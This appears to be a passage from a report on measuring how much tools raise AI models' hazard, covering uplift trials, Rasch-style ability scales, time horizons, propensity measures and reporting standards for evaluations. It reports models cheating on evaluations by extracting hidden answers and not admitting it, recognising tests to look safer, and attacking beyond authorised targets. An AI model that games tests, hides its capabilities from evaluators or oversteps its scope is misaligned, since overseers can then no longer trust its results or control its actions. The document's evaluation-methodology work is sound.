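In an uplift trial, the AI is the tool, and the expertise of the person using it corresponds to the capability of a model that holds a tool. To find out whether the AI's contribution depends on who is using it, researchers would have to assign both novices and trained people to work with and without AI, then test whether AI changes the two groups' results by different amounts.

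Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask better questions and notice when an answer is wrong. If so, AI would help them more than it helps novices. But experts may also succeed without AI, which would leave it little to add. The difference matters for policy because AI that mainly helps novices increases the number of people who could do serious harm, while AI that mainly helps trained people makes a small group more dangerous without enlarging it. In the second case, tests with novices would miss most of the hazard.

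The existing trial can't settle this. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect depended on prior experience in biology (*P* = 0.27), but they could check this for only one task, and nearly all of the participants were novices, so experience varied little. In *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) warn against reading much into an apparent lack of difference unless the study was designed to detect one.

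A trial designed for this purpose would have to be large. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 5% to 10% for novices and from 40% to 60% for trained people. Detecting the 15-point interaction would take about 216 people in each of the four groups, or about 860 in total, by the same formula as for the two models. Measuring how far people get, not just whether they finish, could reduce that number.

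The researchers could also add groups whose AI has its own tools, such as software that checks a design or runs laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues caution that their results don't cover such systems. Comparing these groups with groups using the same AI without tools would show how much the tools help novices and how much they help experts. Neither the existing trial nor a test of the model alone can show this.

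## Placing models and tasks on one scale of difficulty

The experiments in the previous section take hundreds of runs to measure one tool with two models, and an evaluator has to repeat them for each new model. To predict whether a tool will be hazardous with a model it has not been tested with, the evaluator needs a way to reuse earlier results.

Evaluators can score every model's ability and every task's difficulty on the same scale. The gap between the two scores predicts how often the model will succeed at the task, even if nobody has tested that model on that task.

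### Estimating ability and difficulty from a table of results

*Item response theory* (IRT) is a statistical method from educational testing that places exam candidates and questions on one scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, uses the S-shaped formula from the earlier worked example, in which the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. That example assumed values for ability and difficulty, but in practice we have to estimate them from successes and failures.

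Suppose an evaluator gives three models 100 runs at each of four tasks. Two are harmless security exercises. The other two are the same harmful task, breaking into a neighbouring machine, entered once without a tool that scans for weaknesses and once with it. A newer model, D, has done only the exercises. The numbers are invented:

| Model | Easier exercise | Harder exercise | Break-in without tool | Break-in with tool |
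|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% | 5% | 27% |
| B | 73% | 27% | 12% | 50% |
| C | 88% | 50% | 27% | 73% |
| D | 95% | 73% | not tested | not tested |

The estimates take three steps:

1. Convert each success rate to log-odds. A rate of 12% becomes ln(0.12/0.88), or about −2, and 50% becomes 0.
2. Compare the rows. B's log-odds are about 1 higher than A's on every task, and C's are about 1 higher than B's. Only the gaps matter, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. The evaluator can therefore set B's ability to 0, which makes A's −1 and C's 1.
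3. Compare the columns. For a model with ability 0, the log-odds are simply the difficulty with its sign reversed, so B's row gives difficulties of −1, 1, 2 and 0. The other rows agree.

The tool lowers the difficulty of the break-in from 2 to 0. D's results on the exercises imply an ability of about 2, so D should manage the break-in 50% of the time without the tool and 88% with it. The evaluator gets this prediction without asking D to break into anything.

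Once a limit on the success rate has been chosen, the scale also shows which models exceed it only with the tool. If the limit is 10%, models with an ability above −0.2 exceed it without the tool, and models with an ability above −2.2 exceed it with the tool. Model A lies between these two values, so it exceeds the limit only with the tool. Models B, C and D exceed it either way.

Real software searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the whole table of results most probable. It doesn't average log-odds, because a model that fails every time would have log-odds of minus infinity. The search also works when the table has gaps, or when each model tries each of many tasks only once.

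The invented tool lowers the difficulty equally for every model, but real tools may not. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a common extension of the Rasch model that also gives each task a slope, which sets how sharply success rises with ability. Suppose the break-in has a slope of 1 without the tool and 2 with it. Success rates with the tool would then be 12% for A, 50% for B and 88% for C. The tool would multiply A's odds of success by about 3 and C's by about 20.

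A tool can therefore make a task easier for every model or make success depend more on ability. The second effect is closer to the claim that a tool is hazardous only for capable models. An evaluator can look for either effect by entering the task twice, once with the tool and once without, if several models of different ability have tried both versions.

### Fitted scales for current agents

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to 11,000 attempts by 11 current AI agents, each of which tried 250 defensive tasks four times. In each attempt, the agent had an hour to find and repair weaknesses that the researchers had planted in real software, without knowing what or where they were.

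The agents fell into three tiers. On a task of median difficulty, the statistical model predicts a success rate of 77% for the top tier, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the bottom tier. The gap between the top and bottom tiers is about 1.5 log-odds. A tool that lowered a task's difficulty by that amount would let a bottom-tier agent do as well as a top-tier agent without the tool.

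Because every agent tried every task equally often, the fitted abilities rank the agents in the same order as their plain success rates. The fitted model adds each task's position on the same scale. It places 66 of the 250 tasks above the strongest agent's ability, so it predicts that even this agent would usually fail at them.

A single ability score per agent leaves out a good deal, though. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus never did. On a single scale, the agent with the higher ability should be more likely to succeed at every task, so such reversals can only be explained as chance. The two agents had similar overall success rates, so they should also have had a mixture of successes and failures on about the same number of tasks, but Opus did on 66 and Astra on only 44. This difference in consistency matters for attacks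 that need only one success, because an inconsistent agent gains more from trying again.

The ability scores reflect more than the models' skill, too. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the developer's safety filter blocked it. They also ran the models in different scaffolds, so each score measures a model and its scaffold together.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, try to separate the two. They give the model and the scaffold an ability each and add them:

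log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

A scaffold includes an agent's tools and instructions, so this is close to predicting how a new pair of model and tool will perform. The formula assumes that a scaffold shifts the log-odds equally for every model.

To test it, they hid all the results for some combinations of model and scaffold, then predicted them from results for the same model in other scaffolds and the same scaffold with other models. They scored the predictions by AUC, which measures how often a randomly chosen success had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the method scored 0.930. A version that had seen the hidden results did only slightly better, at 0.949.

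The result is impressive, but part of it comes from the tasks rather than the agents. Predicting each task's average success rate, regardless of the agent, scored 0.852. A scaffold also combines tools with prompts and other software, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one tool. *Corral*, a framework in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), gives a more direct comparison by varying models and scaffolds separately on a fixed set of tasks.

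Ge and colleagues warn that their formula may stop working as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. A model trained to use one scaffold may gain more from it than the model's ability and the scaffold's usual effect would suggest.

Even so, a rough prediction can save a lot of testing. The usual way to improve it is to run the model on tasks it should pass about half of the time, because these give the most information about its ability. A task it almost always fails gives little information per run. Ge and colleagues could estimate a new combination's ability before running it on any task, about as accurately as an evaluator who had run it on ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, starting with this estimate no longer made a difference.

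### Difficulty as human working time

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. For each model, it fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate against the logarithm of this time. The task length at which the model succeeds half of the time is its 50% *time horizon*.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon therefore doubled about six times between the two models. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

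A tool would lengthen a model's horizon on this scale. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour without internet access and four hours with it, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the length of the task doubles. Internet access then doubles the horizon twice, which adds 1.2 to the log-odds and raises the success rate on a one-hour task from 50% to 77%.

Human time has an advantage over fitted difficulty because it does not depend on which AI models have tried the task. The two measures seem related. Ge and colleagues cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that fitted difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time.

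The time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. Reading 10,000 log entries takes a person days, mostly because it is tedious, but a model may do it in minutes. The time also depends on the person's tools. If a security tester needs eight hours by hand but one hour with a scanner, the evaluator has to choose which figure to use. Using eight hours for the model's runs without the scanner and one hour for its runs with it would partly hide the scanner's effect, because the same task would count as shorter when the model has the scanner.

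In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI instead measured progress in a fixed environment, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), agents completed an average of 1.7 steps using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 9.8 using Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The network and the budget stayed the same, so the improvement came from the agents.

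However, the steps are not equally hard. The best single run in that paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI equates to about six of the 14 hours an expert would need for the whole attack. That is 69% of the steps but only 43% of the expert's time. The expert would therefore average about 16 minutes on each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes on each of the last ten. AISI later reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts.

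An evaluator could not simply enter the 32 steps into a Rasch model as separate tasks. An agent that gets stuck at step 10 never tries step 11, and counting the untried steps as failures would make them look harder than they are.

### Rating what a task demands

People or language models can also rate a task's difficulty by reading it. In ADeLe, a framework that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build on, a language model rates each task on written scales for 18 kinds of cognitive demand. The evaluator then looks at how the tested model's success rate falls as each demand rises. This gives a profile of abilities instead of one number, and the profile doesn't depend on how other models performed.

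This approach could help explain a tool's effect. A weakness scanner, for instance, might greatly reduce the specialist knowledge needed for a break-in, but not the planning. The scanner should then be most useful to a model that plans well but knows little about security. A model that can't plan would gain almost nothing, and one that already has the knowledge wouldn't need the scanner.

An evaluator can also use ratings to place a task on the scale without running it, which helps when the task is too dangerous to run. These predictions are much less accurate than ones based on actual results. Ge and colleagues used a language model's ratings to predict results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that they had left out of their data entirely. The AUC was 0.696, compared with 0.571 for a simple baseline and 0.913 for a model fitted to the actual results. Without any results for a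 new kind of task, an evaluator can get a first estimate of its difficulty, but probably not one precise enough to decide who should have a tool.

### When a capable model may not attempt the harm

All of these scales predict success when a model tries, so they don't capture differences in how often models try. Mythos 5 and the models Anthropic compared with it differed greatly in how often they began the attack on the open-source project, even from the same starting point.

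Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose a scale for propensities, which, unlike abilities, can be too strong as well as too weak. In their example, a model can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. A model chooses correctly only if its aversion to risk lies within a band between these extremes.

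Their formula multiplies two S-shaped curves, one rising at the lower edge of the band and one falling at the upper edge:

probability = *A* × *S*(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × *S*(*a*(*u* − *θ*))

Here *S* is the same S-shaped function as in the Rasch model, *θ* is the model's propensity, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper edges of the band, and *a* sets how sharp the edges are. The factor *A* rescales the curve so that the probability is 1 in the middle of the band and, with a further adjustment for narrow bands, about one half at the edges. As *u* goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary curve for ability.

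Some harms might follow the same shape, with the danger greatest somewhere between extreme caution and extreme recklessness. A very cautious agent would not try to break into a neighbouring machine, while a very reckless one might attract so much attention that the defenders stop it. A test that found less harm from a reckless model than from a moderately cautious one could therefore still be correct.

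Accounting for propensity can also reverse a ranking by ability. With the tool, model C in the invented example succeeds at 73% of the break-ins it attempts and model B at 50%. If C attempts a break-in on 1% of occasions and B on 20%, and their success rates stay the same, C breaks in on about 0.7% of occasions and B on 10%, so giving the tool to B is more dangerous even though B is less capable.

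A low propensity is less reassuring than a low ability, because instructions can change a model's propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push 12 models towards or away from four tendencies, including risk-taking and answering questions beyond their knowledge. For most combinations of model and tendency, the measured propensity closely followed the prompt, though some models followed it less closely on some tendencies. An evaluator would therefore need to measure propensity under a range of instructions, including ones that a careless or malicious operator might write.

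The evidence that the method improves predictions is modest so far. On six existing benchmarks, adding ratings of propensity to ratings of ability raised the AUC by 0.019 on average when the researchers predicted results for a benchmark left out of the training data. Predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. When the training data included questions from all six benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. The benchmarks also tested question answering, not tool use. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks, but have not tested this.

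The ratings are another weak point. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, including need for power and conformity. One language model wrote questions with an intended band, and another rated the band without seeing the intended answer. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 questions and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%, but an error of one level can matter on a scale with only seven.

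Each of the intended bands also runs to one end of the scale, so each question tests whether a model has too much of a tendency or too little, but not both. An ordinary S-shaped curve would fit such questions about as well as a band. The battery doesn't yet include measurements of actual models.

### The objection that fitted scales don't measure capability

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities and propensities are *dispositions*, meaning facts about what a system would do under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A wine glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A capability shows in how behaviour changes as the task becomes more demanding, and a propensity shows in how behaviour changes with the incentives.

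Engineers measure how fragile a glass is by finding the force at which it breaks. Voudouris and colleagues complain that AI evaluators do nothing comparable. They compare a benchmark score to taking the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping eight things into it, including a piece of chocolate and a hand, and reporting 62.5% because five of them reacted. This percentage would rise with hotter tea, but it doesn't measure the tea's temperature.

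They make a similar objection to IRT when it estimates difficulty only from models' performance. A high difficulty then means that many models failed, and a high ability means that a model succeeded where others failed. Evaluators can't tell from either number what made the task hard. One break-in may be difficult because the flaw is obscure and another because the attack takes 20 steps, yet both can have a difficulty of 2. An evaluator who had only this number wouldn't know which one a weakness scanner would make easier.

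Voudouris and colleagues also object that the estimates depend on which other models are in the table, whereas a real capability should not. This problem is more serious when the formula fits poorly. In the first invented example, dropping model A leaves the tool's effect at 2, because the tool helps every model equally. In the version with the steeper slope, the tool adds 1 unit of log-odds for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. An evaluator who averaged these effects would report 2 with all three models and 2.5 without A for the same tool.

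Their alternative has three steps. Applied to a shell that a model might use to break into other machines, they would look roughly like this:

1. *Hypothesise which properties of the situation cause success or failure.* The evaluator might propose the number of machines that the attack has to pass through, and whether the flaws in them are publicly documented.
2. *Measure those properties independently of the model's performance.* Before any run, the evaluator counts the machines and checks each flaw against public databases.
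3. *Vary the properties and record how the probability of success changes.* The evaluator builds networks with chains of one to eight machines, with documented and undocumented flaws, and runs the same model many times on each, with and without the shell.

The result might be that the model with the shell succeeds at least half of the time on chains of up to five machines if the flaws are documented, but only on chains of up to two if they are not. An operator would learn much more from this about when the shell is hazardous than from a single difficulty value. They could count the machines in a real network and check whether their flaws are documented, without needing results from any other model.

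The method could also help with tasks that are too dangerous to run. Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the same properties in harmless tasks and extrapolating to the dangerous ones, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. They admit that the main scientific difficulty is finding properties that harmless and dangerous tasks share. Nobody yet has a good theory of what makes security tasks hard for language models, so an evaluator's first hypotheses may well be wrong.

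A model with access to tools can have different capabilities from the same model without them, so evaluators have to say which of the two they are testing.

### Why the theory of capability matters for tools

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every evaluation already assumes some theory of what capability is, and that evaluators should state that theory. For example, reporting an average score treats all questions as equally informative. A Rasch model assumes one underlying ability. Other theories from educational testing assume several separate skills and specify which ones each question needs.

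The choice of measurement method can change the conclusion. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models, and average scores and fitted abilities ranked them in mostly the same order. But one model that was equally accurate on two sets of questions had a higher fitted ability on one set because its questions were harder. Two theories based on separate skills also led to different conclusions about the models' social reasoning, because only one of them allowed wrong answers to be attributed to missing knowledge of the world rather than to poor social reasoning.

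The choice of theory affects whether an evaluator can find a threshold in a tool's hazard. Suppose an AI model can break into a network only if it can map the network, write an attack program and reuse stolen passwords. A tool that supplies the attack program takes a model with the other two skills from almost certain failure to almost certain success, but it doesn't help a model that can't map the network. The tool is therefore hazardous only when certain models hold it. Under a Rasch model, the tool multiplies every AI model's odds of success by the same amount, so an evaluator who fits only a Rasch model has ruled out a sharp threshold before looking at the data.

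### What would justify a fitted scale

The best defence of fitted scales is that they predict well. An operator deciding whether to give model D a scanner needs to know how often D will break in, and can act on a reliable estimate without knowing what explains it. The score of 0.930 for unseen combinations of model and scaffold suggests that reliable estimates are possible. Voudouris and colleagues note that thermometers improved while scientists still had the wrong theory of heat, although they credit the improvement to scientists stating their assumptions.

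Entering the same task on the scale twice, with and without a tool, also answers part of the objection. The evaluator has deliberately changed only the tool, so the tool caused the fall in difficulty, even if the scale doesn't explain how the tool works.

Jo and Wilson respond to the case for prediction by arguing that prediction and interpretation should complement each other, and that a score nobody can interpret may hide how a model fails. The existing predictions also leave out the cases that matter most for hazard. Ge and colleagues chose at random which combinations to hide, so most of the hidden ones were probably no more capable than those left in the data, but an evaluator usually wants to know about a model stronger than any tested so far. In addition, AUC measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. A method that predicted 2% for every failure and 4% for every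 success would get a perfect score, but its estimates of expected harm would be far too low.

A better test would set aside the strongest models, publish their predicted success rates with and without the tool, and then run them. In the invented example, D's predicted success rate with the scanner was 88%. A result between roughly 77% and 94% would be consistent with that prediction, given the uncertainty in the estimates and chance variation in 100 new runs. If D managed only 55%, barely more than its predicted rate without the scanner, the assumption that the tool helps every model equally would be wrong.

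A second experiment could test fitted scales against the causal approach. An evaluator would choose two groups of break-ins with the same fitted difficulty, one hard because the flaws are obscure and the other because the attacks are long. The evaluator would then give the models a tool that only finds flaws. A scale with one fixed effect for the tool predicts the same improvement in both groups, while the causal approach predicts a much larger improvement in the group with obscure flaws. If the causal approach is right, an evaluator who knows only a new break-in's difficulty will often misjudge how much the tool helps, even if the scale fitted the earlier results well.

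## Why a test can understate the hazard

The comparisons and fitted scales in the last two sections both depend on how often a model succeeds in tests. If a model with a shell fails to break into a neighbouring machine, it may lack the skill, or something about the test may have kept it from using the skill. When a model fails in every one of a small number of runs, its true success rate could still be sizeable, much as the 44 clean runs in AISI's July tests didn't rule out a sizeable rate of unsanctioned actions. More runs solve that problem, but they don't correct a fault that affects every run.

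### Weak software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, at different reasoning settings, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With both at maximum reasoning, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap.

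ARC Prize's Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness differ in how much information the model keeps between turns. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need in later turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

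OpenAI had described the same problem for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Fixing both raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. At maximum reasoning, Astra's better runs cost about $17,000 and the worse ones $26,000, so a bigger budget can't explain the improvement.

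Nothing a model does in a puzzle game can cause harm, so these scores measure Astra's capability but not how often it would do damage. They are relevant to hazard because a computer break-in also takes many steps. The model has to remember which machines and passwords it has found, so a harness that loses this information could make a dangerous model look harmless.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, by 28 percentage points. The study's results went against its preregistered prediction that stronger models would need less help from their scaffold. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures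 reduces the gap to 14. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference.

Weak elicitation can make an evaluator underestimate or overestimate a tool's marginal hazard. Suppose a poor harness makes every model in the earlier worked example look 3 units less capable. The evaluator would find that the tool adds 11 percentage points to the middle model's success rate, when it really adds 61, and 61 points to the strong model's, when it really adds 11. The evaluator might then withhold the tool and consider the problem solved, although the strong model usually succeeds without it.

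In an example protocol from 2024, METR proposes treating elicitation as good enough if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance. Evaluators refine the prompts and software on practice tasks, then measure the model on separate ones. METR also wants someone to read the transcript of every run that scored below full marks, in case the task or the software caused the failure.

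### Budgets that run out

A model may also fail because it runs out of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the 80% time horizon of leading models on hacking tasks at about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and at about 14 hours with 50 million.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. No model that AISI tested could finish its 32-step network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have seen only failures.

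Testing at a small inference budget can understate the hazard more as models improve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks more reliably. If a new model scores about the same as an old one at a small budget, an operator who gives it the same tools may be overlooking a large difference in what the two models can do at a larger budget.

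More tokens don't always help much, though. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average. On the medical questions in HealthBench, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points.

Hitting the token limit does not prove that the budget was too small. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit the limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking problems. But its success rate hardly changed across a range of simulated limits, which suggests that it was spending its tokens unproductively.

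Evaluators can check whether a larger budget would raise the score by plotting success against budget and seeing whether the curve has levelled off. This can get expensive. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues used, all ten models were still improving on AISI's short hacking tasks at the cap of 50 million tokens. METR's protocol suggests a computing budget of at least twice what human labour would cost. If an expert would need 20 hours at £100 an hour to break into a network, the model would get at least £4,000 of computing for each attempt. If the curve is still rising when the money runs out, the score is a lower bound for that setup.

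### Tools that nobody listed

An evaluator who tests a model with each of ten tools separately has ten conditions to run. The same tools also form

pairs = (10 × 9) / 2 = 45

triples = (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2) = 120

and 1,013 groups of two or more in total. If the model writes one more tool for itself, that adds 10 pairs and 45 triples.

Strong models write their own tools. When ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code, the model built new software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. A list of the tools Astra was given would include none of these programs, although they were among its reachable capabilities.

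*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often harmless-looking additions become risky in pairs. The study examined 1,520 *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do, and looked for ten dangerous combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the internet. Individually, 651 of the skills had none of these combinations, but an automatic scan flagged 22% of the 211,575 pairs they form.

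After a person checked a sample of 200 combinations flagged by the scan, Wang and colleagues estimated that only 18% of all such flags were real risks. They roughly estimate that 4% of the pairs are risky. At that rate, ten skills picked at random from the 651 would contain nearly two risky pairs on average, even though each skill would pass inspection by itself.

Models differ widely in what they do with a risky pair of skills. Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models the same pairs and asked them to download a program and run it. Haiku 4.5 issued commands for both steps in all nine trials. Opus 4.7 stopped after the download in eight trials and refused in one, while Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

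In a separate check with six models from other developers, the skills did not make the models more willing. The models went along with the request in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair of skills and in 17 of 18 with no skills. But this check recorded only the models' written replies, so it measured willingness and not ability, which can depend on things like having an internet connection to download files.

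Giving the model all ten tools at once makes every combination available in a single test. That is closer to real use, but the model may take the easiest route every time and never try the others. Software testers handle a similar problem with *covering arrays*, which are small sets of configurations chosen to include many combinations. Ten tools that can each be on or off give 1,024 configurations, but 13 well-chosen ones include every on-off pattern for any three tools. Each configuration still needs repeated runs because the model's behavior varies. The array also covers only the tools the evaluator knows about, so the evaluator must also log whatever the model builds, downloads or connects to.

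### Tasks that are too short

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got very different answers depending on how it scored cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

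| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most useful for finding where the model begins to fail. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives a figure far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

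Scoring cheating as failure may understate the hazard, even though it makes sense when a test measures whether a model can do the work as intended. A model that finds a flaw in its test environment and uses it to reach hidden files has used a skill that would help in a real break-in. Evaluators also have to notice the cheating. Every model that AISI tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

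Near-perfect scores make a horizon hard to estimate even without cheating. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without failures, the evaluator can't see the task length at which the success rate drops to half.

Suppose the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles, as in the earlier example. A model that succeeds at 95% of 12-hour tasks would then have a 50% horizon of about 360 hours, and one that succeeds at 99% would have a 50% horizon of about 2,400 hours. Either model could plausibly succeed 30 times in a row, so the evaluator couldn't tell which one they had. AISI's 14-hour estimate for larger budgets is also longer than the longest task in this set, so it probably relies on extrapolation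 too.

Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of work to build and time. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. Until better tasks exist, evaluators can report the hardest task the model completed and state that they didn't find its limit.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide what it can do. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not report how often this occurred.

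Suppose a model would attack an out-of-scope machine in 20% of ordinary runs, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 10% of tests, evaluators will measure an attack rate of 18%. If a later version is just as dangerous in use but recognises 80% of tests, they will measure 4%. Similarly, METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

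Even if a model doesn't recognise the test, a low rate of misbehaviour may not carry over to other conditions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra completed attacks far more often than Sol.

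The two tests used different tasks and counted different things, and these figures are not evidence that Astra recognised OpenAI's test. Still, an operator who had seen only the 0% result would have been unprepared for what Astra did in AISI's simulation.

To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, evaluators can run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Records of real use provide a further check. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of its staff's use of Sol with revealing relevant incidents. METR also argues that traditional testing before release can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring, because finding this out requires deep access to the developer's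 internal systems.

### How tests can overstate the hazard

Evaluators who try to avoid these errors may overstate the hazard instead. AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers for its July tests, and OpenAI's 48% rate for Sol was also measured without production safeguards. Such results help estimate what someone could do after stealing a model or getting around its filters, but they overstate the hazard from an ordinary customer, who gets the model with the filters on.

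Feedback on whether an answer is correct can also raise scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Retries added 25.2 points to the success rate when models received this feedback and 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the smaller gain overstates the benefit to a real user, who would have to know which answer to trust, because the scoring gave credit if any of the answers was right.

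Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the type of harm. An attacker can see immediately whether a stolen password works, but someone following a model's laboratory instructions may not find out for weeks that a step has failed.

Test targets are often easier than real ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts at the 32-step attack came under these conditions. If each step had carried an independent 2% chance that defenders would notice and stop the attack, the chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed would have been

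0.98^32 ≈ 0.52

and the success rate would have dropped from 30% to about 16%. With a 5% chance per step, it would have dropped to about 6%.

A capable model might adapt by attacking more quietly, so real defences may reduce its success rate by less than the reduction measured in a test. The strong defences in AISI's Zero Energy test, for example, did not stop GPT-6 Astra.

### What a report has to state

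According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the evaluators elicited them is a claim about a test configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds, together with the test conditions. This is good advice, but whether a result is a lower bound depends on the attacker and the target. A 30% success rate with filters off and no defenders may understate what a well-funded attacker with a better harness could achieve against a similar network, but it probably overstates what an ordinary customer could do to a well-defended bank.

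People can easily leave out the test conditions when they repeat a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

For a test of a tool's hazard, readers need at least the following:

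| What to state | What readers can judge from it |
|---|---|
| The harness, how it handles memory, and whether the evaluators tried others | Whether better software would raise the score |
| The budget and number of attempts, with success plotted against budget | Whether the model ran out of tokens or had stopped making progress |
| All tools, permissions and network connections, and anything the model built or obtained | Whether the test covered what the model can reach in use |
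| The longest task, and how the evaluators scored cheating | Whether the test found the model's limit |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | Whether its behaviour is likely to carry over to ordinary use |
| The instructions, hints, filters and defences | Whether the test was easier or harder than the real setting |

The finding that "the model failed to break in with a shell" is more useful if the evaluator also reports how the test was run. For example, the report could say that the model failed in all 50 attempts, using its developer's recommended harness and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and that its progress levelled off at about 20 million tokens. It could add that the model had no internet access, its filters were off, and nobody defended the target.

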